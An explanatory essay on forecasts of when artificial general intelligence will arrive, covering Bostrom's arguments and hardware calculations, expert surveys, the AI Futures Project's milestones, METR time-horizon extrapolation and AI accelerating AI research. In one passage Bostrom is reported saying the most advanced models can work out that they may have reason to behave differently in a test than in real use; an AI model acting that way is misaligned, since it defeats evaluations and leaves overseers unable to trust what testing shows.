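# When artificial general intelligence will arrive: Bostrom's forecasts and why expert estimates span centuries

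## The question and where the range of five to five hundred years comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of task, such as playing chess. Some writers would call a machine AGI if it could take over most jobs, while others require it to learn as flexibly as a person and to match human vision and manual skill. Researchers have aimed to build a general machine since the field began in the 1950s, but they have never agreed on how long it would take.

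In October 2017, Byron Reese, who ran the technology research firm Gigaom, interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom on Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI*. Bostrom had written the book *Superintelligence* and was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Reese told him that he had been trying to work out when people expect AGI, and that from those in the industry "who have written some code or something" he got a range "between five and five-hundred years". Reese thought the width of the range was telling in itself. His question to Bostrom, however, was what people who dismiss the subject get wrong. Bostrom answered that they are overconfident and would do better to spread their belief over a wide span of dates.

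Reese kept using the figure. In an interview with Foerch, in *How AI Will Make Everybody—and Everything—Smarter*, he compared it to a dry cleaner saying that a shirt will be ready in five to 500 days. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the dry cleaner is one person who doesn't know how his own shop runs, while Reese was pooling answers from many people, each of whom may have had a fairly definite date in mind. A range also includes only the earliest and latest answers, so it can widen but never narrow as more people reply. Reese told Foerch that the consensus was probably more like 20 to 25 years and always had been, so it seems that most of the people he asked gave answers nowhere near either end.

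Reese attributed the disagreement to five things, which he covered in a series of very short Gigaom episodes. One is how close people think we are to an "unsupervised learner", a system that could take in the internet and make sense of it without human help. Large language models now learn most of what they know from unlabelled text, which removes much of this particular disagreement. Another, covered in the February 25 episode, is how hard intelligence is. People who expect general intelligence early suspect that a few laws govern it, much as Newton's laws govern motion, and they point out that the genetic code behind a brain is quite short. Those who expect it late see the brain as a collection of separate tricks that engineers will have to work out one at a time. In the February 27 episode, Reese also asks whether narrow systems will become general through steady improvement, or whether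 general intelligence is a different thing that nobody has started to build. He told Foerch that he estimated about 60% of the practitioners he had asked considered the two to be different technologies.

### Ford's eighteen dates

In *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford (2018) asked a more exact question. Between February and August 2018, he interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Bostrom, and asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Five declined, and only two of the 18 who answered let him print their names. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and director of engineering at Google, gave the earliest date, 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks AGI is too distant for anyone to say much about its dangers today, gave the latest, 2200.

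| Year | Years from 2018 | People who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | 11 | 1 |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 |

Ford gives the mean as 2099. The median is 2093, and a single extreme answer would not move it far. Including the five people who refused to answer would shift the median by at most 25 years, to 2118 if they all expected AGI after 2200 or never, or to 2068 if they all expected it before 2029. The mean would be undefined if even one of them answered "never".

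Thirteen of the 18 dates are a whole number of decades from 2018, including three at fifty years and three at a hundred. Detailed calculations would rarely produce so many round numbers, so these look like rough impressions of how far away AGI is. Ford notes that most other surveys had put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. Only one of his 18 dates falls in that range, at its edge.

Ford told The Verge that younger researchers probably lean towards earlier dates, and noted that several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's slumps. He added that people with early dates may have stayed anonymous for fear of being held to them. As in Reese's account, his interviewees were divided between those who thought researchers already have most of the basic tools and those who thought many fundamental breakthroughs are still missing. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote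 the field's standard textbook, was in the second group. He said the missing breakthroughs have "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", which makes any date for them hard to defend.

Both collections are informal. Reese did not tell Bostrom how many people his range was based on or exactly what he had asked them, and Ford, who calls his own survey "very informal", chose interviewees he judged important. A poll taken the same year at a conference on human-level AI suggests how much the results can depend on who is asked. Brooks reports that 37% of its respondents expected human-level AI in five to ten years. A further 28% expected it to take 20 years and 2% thought it would never exist, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). So nearly two thirds of the respondents expected it within about 20 years, against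 three of Ford's 18. The conference was hardly a better sample of the field, since its attendees were presumably already interested in human-level AI.

### Dates, distributions and conditions

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is better stated as an arrival distribution than as a single year. The distribution gives, for each year, the probability that AGI exists by then. It is usually summarized by three dates, the years by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The 50% date is the forecaster's median. Someone whose three dates are 2035, 2060 and 2150 can consistently see a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a 10% chance that it has not arrived by 2150. The probability doesn't have to reach 100%. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that nobody ever builds AGI can have a 50% date but no 90% date.

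The range "five to five hundred years" fits two very different states of opinion. In the first, everyone in the industry agrees that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, a 50% chance within fifty and a 90% chance within five hundred. When Reese asks when AGI will come, one person gives the earliest date worth taking seriously and another gives the date by which it is nearly certain, so he hears "five" and "five hundred" from people who hold the same view. The range then reflects uncertainty within each person, and nobody need have made a mistake. In the second, half the industry feels sure of a date about five years away and the other half feels sure of one about five hundred years away. Reese hears the same two numbers, but here the range reflects disagreement between people, and at least one camp is badly wrong.

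Ford's question removes part of this ambiguity, because he fixed the probability at 50%. His 18 dates are all medians, so the 171 years between Kurzweil and Brooks cannot come from one man quoting his 10% date and the other his 90% date. How unsure each of them was is another matter, and a list of medians cannot settle it. (Ford adds that many of his interviewees, including some who refused to name a year, did give him intervals.)

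Different definitions of AGI can widen the range of forecasts as much as differences of opinion do. In Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI*, Richard Socher, who runs an AI search company, gives two forecasts that together cover most of the distance between Kurzweil's and Brooks's. If AGI means that AI automates 80% of jobs, he expects it in three to five years. If it means a machine that learns like a human and matches very logical people in language, vision and movement, he expects it in 10 to 200 years.

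Many forecasts also carry a condition. Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled several groups of researchers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates on the assumption, in the wording Ogilvy reproduces, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A person who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2100 on that assumption, but also sees a 10% chance of a war or other catastrophe that would stop the work for the rest of the century, has an unconditional probability of 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Conditional dates therefore tend to be earlier than the dates the same people would give without the condition, and the gap is larger for people who think such a disruption is more likely.

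### The machine premise

Beneath all these dates lies an assumption that forecasters often leave unspoken. Reese laid it out for Foerch as the argument that AGI is possible at all: the brain is a machine, the mind and consciousness are mechanistic processes, and therefore people can build a general AI. (He does not believe it himself.) The machine premise, as the term is used here, is the claim that the brain's abilities are those of a physical mechanism and that a computer could reproduce them. For a forecast, "could" has to mean that people could do it in practice, and so the premise comes apart into three claims:

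1. The brain is a physical system, and its abilities come from physical processes alone.
2. A computer could reproduce what the brain does.
3. People could find a program that does this, and run it with resources they can get.

Reese uses "therefore" to go straight from the first claim on this list to the last, but the steps between can fail. A person may think the brain is wholly physical and still deny that a computer could match it, perhaps because the brain depends on some physical process that no program can simulate. A program may also exist in principle but be impossible to run. Bostrom gave Reese the example of a table listing the right reply to every possible input. It would look intelligent from outside, but the observable universe does not have enough atoms to build it. Or a program might be short and need little computing power but be very hard to find.

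Dates depend mainly on the claim about resources, because chips, money and knowledge of algorithms change from year to year, while whether a computer could ever match a brain does not. Reese tends to run these two questions together. In Gigaom's episode of February 26, he gives as another of his five reasons that people with early dates think humans are "pretty straightforward computational devices", while people with late dates think human abilities are very complicated and not yet understood. But "computational" concerns whether a computer could do the job at all, and "straightforward" concerns how long people will need to find the program. Someone who thinks humans are computational but not straightforward can accept the machine premise and still expect a very long wait.

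Reese's version of the argument also mentions consciousness, the fact that people experience the world. Whether a machine would be conscious is a separate question from the three claims. Bostrom leans towards thinking that the right computation would produce consciousness in silicon as well as in carbon, but he told Reese that the intellectual performance of machines is often best approached without considering consciousness. A machine that did all the intellectual work people do but experienced nothing would still be an AGI, and its arrival date would be the same.

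Writers take four main positions on when AGI will arrive. Bostrom thinks machine intelligence is possible, but that its date is so uncertain that only a wide probability distribution describes it fairly. Others expect AGI within years because they think current methods already provide most of what it requires. Brooks and his supporters expect the work to take a century or more. Some philosophers and scientists deny that brains are computers, and if they are right, a computer program with the full abilities of a person may never arrive.

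## Bostrom's view: machine intelligence is possible, and its date is widely uncertain

Bostrom is fairly sure that people will build a machine with human-level intelligence if science continues, but quite unsure when. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he complained that some reviewers of *Superintelligence* seemed to think he had strong views on the date. He wrote that it was as though a person could believe only that machines will never live up to the hype or that true AI is just around the corner. He is confident that AGI is possible because of the example of the human brain. His early thinking about dates came from a calculation about computer hardware that he made in the 1990s and has since qualified several times.

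### The argument from the brain

Reese put two objections to Bostrom in their interview: nobody has ever built a human-level intelligence, and nobody really understands how the human one works. Bostrom replied, on Gigaom's podcast, that the brain itself shows that such a thing can exist. His argument has four steps:

1. The brain is a finite biological system, about three pounds of tissue, and it has human-level intelligence.
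2. There is no reason to think that the brain is anywhere near the maximum.
3. People can see several routes to an equivalent machine, and none of them seems to contain an obstacle that is impossible in principle to overcome.
4. People will therefore very likely build one eventually, if scientific and technological progress continues.

The brain is good evidence that no physical law forbids human-level intelligence in something small. It is weaker evidence that a digital computer can have the same abilities, and Bostrom mostly assumes that it can. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he mentions Hameroff and Penrose's proposal that the brain relies on quantum effects for its higher abilities, but he calls it implausible and proceeds as if it were false.

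The claim that the brain is far from the physical limit matters because it implies that engineers could match the brain with a quite wasteful design. If the brain were close to the limit, they would have to equal the best that nature allows. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times as much power and could match the brain's performance while being far less efficient.

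Reese's complaint that nobody understands the brain matters less if some routes don't require much understanding. In The Conversation, Bostrom describes four routes to a machine:

- **Borrowing from neuroscience.** Researchers work out the brain's basic principles and put them into a program, without copying the biological detail. They already know that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from reward and that it processes perceptions in layers. Bostrom thinks only a few more principles may be missing.
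- **Working from first principles.** Mathematicians and programmers design an intelligent system with little or no help from biology.
- **Brute force.** Programmers use huge amounts of computing to search for a design, for example with genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. In the extreme case, researchers already have a mathematical recipe for a superintelligent agent, called AIXI, but running it would take a physically impossible amount of computing.
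- **Whole brain emulation.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with microscopes. Software then traces the connections between neurons, and a supercomputer runs the resulting map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves.

Bostrom told Reese that a purely synthetic approach might well succeed sooner than one that reverse-engineers the brain. Emulation is still important to his argument because it needs very advanced equipment but no new deep theory, so people could copy a brain even if nobody ever discovers how intelligence works. He doubts that anyone will complete a faithful copy before another approach succeeds, since researchers would learn enough from partial progress on emulation to build a cruder machine.

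AGI arrives when the fastest route succeeds, so an extra route can make the date earlier but not later. How much earlier depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose three routes each have a 30% chance of success by 2075. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they all depend on the same unknown fact, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. Bostrom's routes are somewhere in between, because emulation and brain-inspired AI both need better neuroscience, and all four routes require that a computer can do what a brain does.

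A person can also accept all four steps and still expect a very long wait. In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked Robin Hanson when computers would be as capable as the brain. He answered that it would take a century or so if people manage to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they don't. His answer depends on the same routes as Bostrom's argument, but he thinks most of them are very slow.

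A lasting political decision not to build machine superintelligence would also break the condition that progress continues. In The Conversation, Bostrom says he thinks only catastrophes that destroy humanity first could prevent machine superintelligence. He had considered a ban in 1998 and thought it might well fail, because profit, military advantage and curiosity all give people reasons to build it.

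### The hardware calculation of 1998

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of the 21st century. He estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then calculated how many times computer speed would have to double from that of the fastest computer in December 1997 to match it.

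His high estimate comes from counting signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 5 × 10³ synapses (its connections to other neurons), and each synapse carries about 10² signals per second. If each signal contains five bits, and each bit counts as one operation, then:

10¹¹ × 5 × 10³ × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Bostrom wrote this as 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher, and might be much lower because many neurons often fire together to send effectively one message.

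His low estimate, 10¹⁴ operations per second, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec started with the retina because programmers already knew how to do one of its jobs, finding edges in an image. He took the computing that a robot vision program needs for that job and scaled it up to the whole brain. This gives 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, compared with 2.5 million when every signal is counted. The method would underestimate the brain's computing if the retina does more than the vision program, or if the cortex uses its neurons more efficiently than the retina does. Bostrom thought the cortex was probably less efficient, since evolution has had more opportunity to optimize a simple task like edge-finding.

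The fastest computer then performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom used "Moore's law" for the observation that processor speed doubles every 18 months, although the latest figures at the time suggested 12. The table below repeats his arithmetic with both doubling times.

| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 12 months | Date if each takes 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
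| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 to 2024 |

His dates for the high estimate fit the unrounded figure, so he seems to have rounded it only when he wrote it down. His 2008 date is about a year later than the arithmetic gives, but neither difference matters much.

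The dates depend little on the brain estimate. Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, which is only ten doublings of computing power, or 10 to 15 years. In a 2005 postscript he added a much more detailed kind of simulation. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons with 2.28 × 10¹³ operations per second, and Bostrom put a whole brain at that level of detail at about 2 × 10¹⁹. His own count of 10¹¹ neurons would give 2 × 10²⁰; his figure fits about 10¹⁰ neurons, roughly the number in the cortex alone. Even the larger number would add only 10 to 15 years to the dates for the unrounded high estimate. So as long as computers keep improving exponentially, uncertainty about how much computing a brain does can spread forecasts over a few decades, but not over a range of five to five hundred years.

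Most of that range must come from uncertainty about software, for which Bostrom had much less evidence. He expected researchers to learn the brain's methods well enough to imitate them, and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, which meant 2012. He was optimistic because the cortex seems to be general-purpose. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, it became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one part of the cortex can learn another's job, perhaps the whole cortex runs on a few learning rules ("maybe as few as two or three"), and researchers only have to find those rules and a rough starting structure.

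Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers. His latest date for the hardware was 2024, so that gives 2034, about the end of the first third of the century. He also expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because AI systems would help build better ones and would run faster as chips improved.

### The hardware came before the ability

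The machines arrived roughly on time. By October 2005, when Bostrom added his third postscript, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and passed Moravec's figure. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. The record doubled about every 12.6 months between 1997 and 2005 and about every 17 months between 2005 and 2018. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law would probably lose its predictive power after about 2012, so he did better here than he had promised. Today one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the low-precision numbers that AI programs use, or ten times Moravec's estimate for a brain. (These comparisons are loose, since a bit arriving at a synapse and an arithmetic operation in a chip are different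 things.)

Bostrom's postscripts of 2005 and 2008 both report no major breakthrough in artificial general intelligence, despite more powerful machines. This is awkward for one argument in the original paper. He had attributed the field's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s to its hardware, which was stuck at about 10⁶ operations per second, the level of an insect. According to Moravec, this happened because computing became cheaper about as fast as budgets shrank, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Bostrom concluded that human-equivalent hardware would remove the cause of the past failure, but hardware may not have been the only obstacle.

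Several things could explain the delay. Moravec's estimate may be too low, in which case adequate hardware did not exist until well after 2005. AI researchers also did not have Blue Gene/L to themselves. And on a computer only as fast as a brain, each attempt to develop a mind that has to learn as a child does would take years, so researchers who want to try many designs need far more computing power than it takes to run one finished design.

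The remaining explanation is that nobody had the right program. Bostrom was right that learning from experience on much faster hardware would get further than typing in facts and rules by hand, but he was wrong about the learning method. He wrote that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its connections, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he expected neuroscience to supply something better. Developers now use backpropagation to train language models with many billions of adjustable connections.

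The calculation is therefore most useful for estimating when AGI might first become feasible, and Bostrom later presented it in much this way. In his 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. By 2017 he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. He told IEEE Spectrum that the cortex performs perhaps 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ operations per second and that machines would soon roughly match that, but that progress in algorithms was harder to predict.

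### Expert medians in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied less on hardware and more on a survey of researchers that he conducted with Müller. The combined medians were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to the book. Bostrom gave reasons to expect such polls to be fairly inaccurate, and concluded only that the prospect of human-level AI deserves attention. He also remarked that twenty years is "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change", presumably because it is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off to check.

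In the book, Bostrom thought the medians put too little probability on late arrival. A 10% chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him, even assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. In The Conversation, he wrote that a 50% chance by 2050 "doesn't seem entirely crazy", but that it could happen much sooner or very much later. So in 2014 he roughly agreed with the experts about the middle of the distribution and expected a longer delay to be more likely than they did, although many readers took him to be announcing that AI was close.

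### Is it overconfident to expect AGI late, or early?

Bostrom told Reese that people who dismiss AGI may be overconfident, such as those who see basically zero chance of it in the next several hundred years. He argued that people have a poor record of predicting which technologies are possible over a century or more, and that the median expert disagrees with the dismissers. He mentioned the survey's 50% dates of 2040 or 2050, but he described the milestone as AI that can do everything humans can do, and the survey had asked only about most human professions. He admitted that these were subjective opinions and that no dataset could prove them right. He told Gigaom that people should instead "learn to think in terms of probability distributions".

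The view he was attacking is a very strong claim, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year until it arrives. Someone who gives it a 1% chance over the next 300 years must then put the yearly chance at about one in 30,000. An expert who in 2017 gave it a 50% chance by 2050 would put the yearly chance at about 2%, some 600 times higher. To defend the lower number, someone would need a very good reason to think that AGI is impossible, or so hard that three centuries of research would almost certainly fail.

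But very few sceptics need to defend it. On the same assumption, someone whose 50% date is 500 years away still sees a 10% chance of AGI within 76 years. If Reese's most pessimistic respondents meant a 50% date when they said "five hundred", Bostrom's charge doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to Brooks's 50% date of 2200 either. Bostrom objects only to leaving out the earlier dates, and a wide distribution can include them and still have a late median.

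The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain that AGI will come soon. A 95% chance within five years means a yearly chance of about 45%. In 2017 this would have contradicted the median expert, who gave only a 10% chance by 2022. Luke Muehlhauser, whose article on predicting AI is in the same reading guide, concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI will take less than 30 years, or that it will take more than a hundred.

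Bostrom's point about track records is weaker over short periods. He was talking about predictions over centuries, whereas someone forecasting the next five years can study existing systems and measure how fast they are improving. Strong enough evidence of this kind can justify confidence in an early date, so Muehlhauser's 30-year limit may be outdated. A forecast that AGI is nearly certain within five years is also easier to test, because everyone will soon know if it was wrong, while nobody alive can check a forecast about the next 300 years.

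*Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, November 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster, will start in 2027. The early date alone doesn't make this estimate overconfident, but leaving little probability for the 2030s and later would, because informed people still disagree about what the evidence means. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith describes the dispute. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, while METR, an organization that tests AI systems, guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic.

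The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar case for wide distributions in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks governments still give too little weight to transformative AI arriving soon, but he rejects the advice to work only on projects that would help if it does, preferring a mixture of projects suited to early and late dates. Bostrom told Reese something similar nine years earlier, although he was mainly addressing people who ignored the early dates, while Ord is also addressing people who ignore the late ones.

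### His statements in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom now talks as though AGI is closer. In 2017 he told Reese that we "probably won't have" it "in a while", and that superintelligence might come "perhaps within the lifetime of people alive today". In 2025 he told The London Standard that "it's all happening now" and that the world appears to be "on the track towards" AGI (quoted in Al-Sibai, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). He said the speed of the previous several years had impressed him.

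In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom says that superintelligence is "now near enough that it is a concern for the present generation" and that he expects rapid developments. He also says that the most advanced models can work out that they may have reason to behave differently in a test than in real use. In a later interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he describes existing systems as close to human level and says they understand human concepts and communicate in very natural language.

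These remarks suggest that Bostrom has moved probability from late dates to early ones, and he cites the progress he has seen as the reason. He doesn't say how far he has moved it. He gives Gulan Media no 10%, 50% or 90% date, and "a concern for the present generation" could describe a median of 2030 or of 2050. Part of the change is in emphasis, since in 2017 he already thought that superintelligence within living people's lifetimes was a real possibility. He doesn't express near-certainty about a particular year in these interviews, so he has not obviously gone against his own advice.

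Bostrom has become less confident that superintelligence will quickly follow human-level AI. He expected this in 1998, and in 2017 he still told Reese that superintelligence would probably come "shortly after". He later told Gulan Media he had learned that AI systems can stay roughly human-level, and able to hold a conversation, for at least several years before superintelligence. A longer interval makes the date of AGI depend more on how AGI is defined, because systems may spend years better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

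In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), his most technical recent work on timing, Bostrom considers when people should launch superintelligence if they care only about those now alive, but he doesn't forecast when AGI will be possible. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would bring cures for ageing and disease. Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. In more elaborate versions, the risk falls as safety research advances, and under many assumptions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The model shows that the date of superintelligence may depend partly on a decision, so a forecaster who wants an unconditional date has to allow for the chance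 that people who could launch it choose to wait.

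## The view that it will arrive within years

People who expect AGI within a few years point to how quickly AI systems are improving at tasks that skilled people do on computers, and they expect AI to speed up its own development. Unlike Bostrom, they mostly don't argue from the brain. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, the earliest of Ford's dates, was long the standard example of an early forecast. By late 2026 it had become fairly ordinary, and some forecasters now expect AGI sooner.

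### Who expects it, and what they mean

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away, which put the latest date at 2035, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He sets a high standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As one test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

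The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by some point between January 2027 and January 2028. OpenAI has the narrower goal of building an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company can set such a goal without thinking it has a 50% chance of meeting it.

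The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich gives no definition, so it is hard to see how he could grade it a year later. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Heads of AI laboratories see unreleased systems, so they know things that outsiders don't. They also benefit when investors and governments believe that AGI is close, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously. Still, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the laboratory heads had been only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months.

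The most detailed early forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. They forecast three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
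- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** An AI system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
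| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men almost agree on how soon the Automated Coder might come, since their 10% dates are within five months of each other. But their 90% dates are forty years apart, so they disagree mainly about how long it could take if it doesn't come soon. Lifland's forecast has an early median and a very long tail, much as Bostrom recommends. Lifland says he pushed his dates later partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

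All three forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so unconditional dates would be later.

### Extending the line

The best-known argument for early dates uses time horizons. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model usually completes the short tasks and fails many of the long ones. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

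Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and about four months more recently. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". To extend the line, a forecaster chooses a target length and calculates:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times 16 hours, or 7.0 doublings. Starting in March 2026, this gives:

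| Target | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | 3.4 | May 2027 (14 months) | March 2028 (24 months) |
| One working year | 7.0 | July 2028 (28 months) | April 2030 (49 months) |

If growth is steadily exponential, even a very large change in the target moves the date by only a few years, as in Bostrom's hardware calculation. A project that would take one person a forty-year career, or 80,000 hours, is only 12.3 doublings away. AI systems would reach it in April 2030 at four months per doubling and in May 2033 at seven. The forecast depends mainly on whether the growth continues.

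This argument doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. Bostrom estimated how much computing a brain does and assumed that a computer could do the same, whereas METR only checks whether an AI system finished the task. Someone who denies that brains are computers can therefore accept every number in the table but still expect the line to flatten at tasks that require something brains have and computers lack. Past measurements can't rule this out.

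It is unclear what horizon an AI system would need to replace human programmers, and Lifland and his co-authors aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

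They also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant. People can often carry on with a project for as long as it takes, checking their work and correcting their mistakes. If AI systems learn to do this as well as people do, their horizon will become effectively infinite within a finite time. A constant doubling time can't produce that, so the doublings would have to speed up. Forecasters who expect this get much earlier dates from the same measurements.

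### Measuring how much AI helps programmers

Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 corresponds to an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

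Nobody knows today's uplift very well. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time matters at least as much, since raising it from five months to ten moves the date to February 2030 even if uplift is already 2.

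The group's model also has a version that extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he guessed many of the inputs himself, and he and his colleagues concede that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

### AI that speeds up AI research

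People who expect AGI within years usually rely on a feedback loop to explain how AI systems that write software well could quickly lead to it. AI systems take over part of the work of designing and testing new AI systems, so better systems arrive sooner and take over still more of the work. The loop would be weak if research is limited mostly by something that AI can't provide more of, such as chips to run experiments on.

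Anthropic has published some evidence that AI is taking over this work. It reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate. The tasks Claude leads first are presumably the easiest to hand over, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer than the first.

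A company could automate a good deal of work without getting much faster overall. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

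METR staff then spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further.

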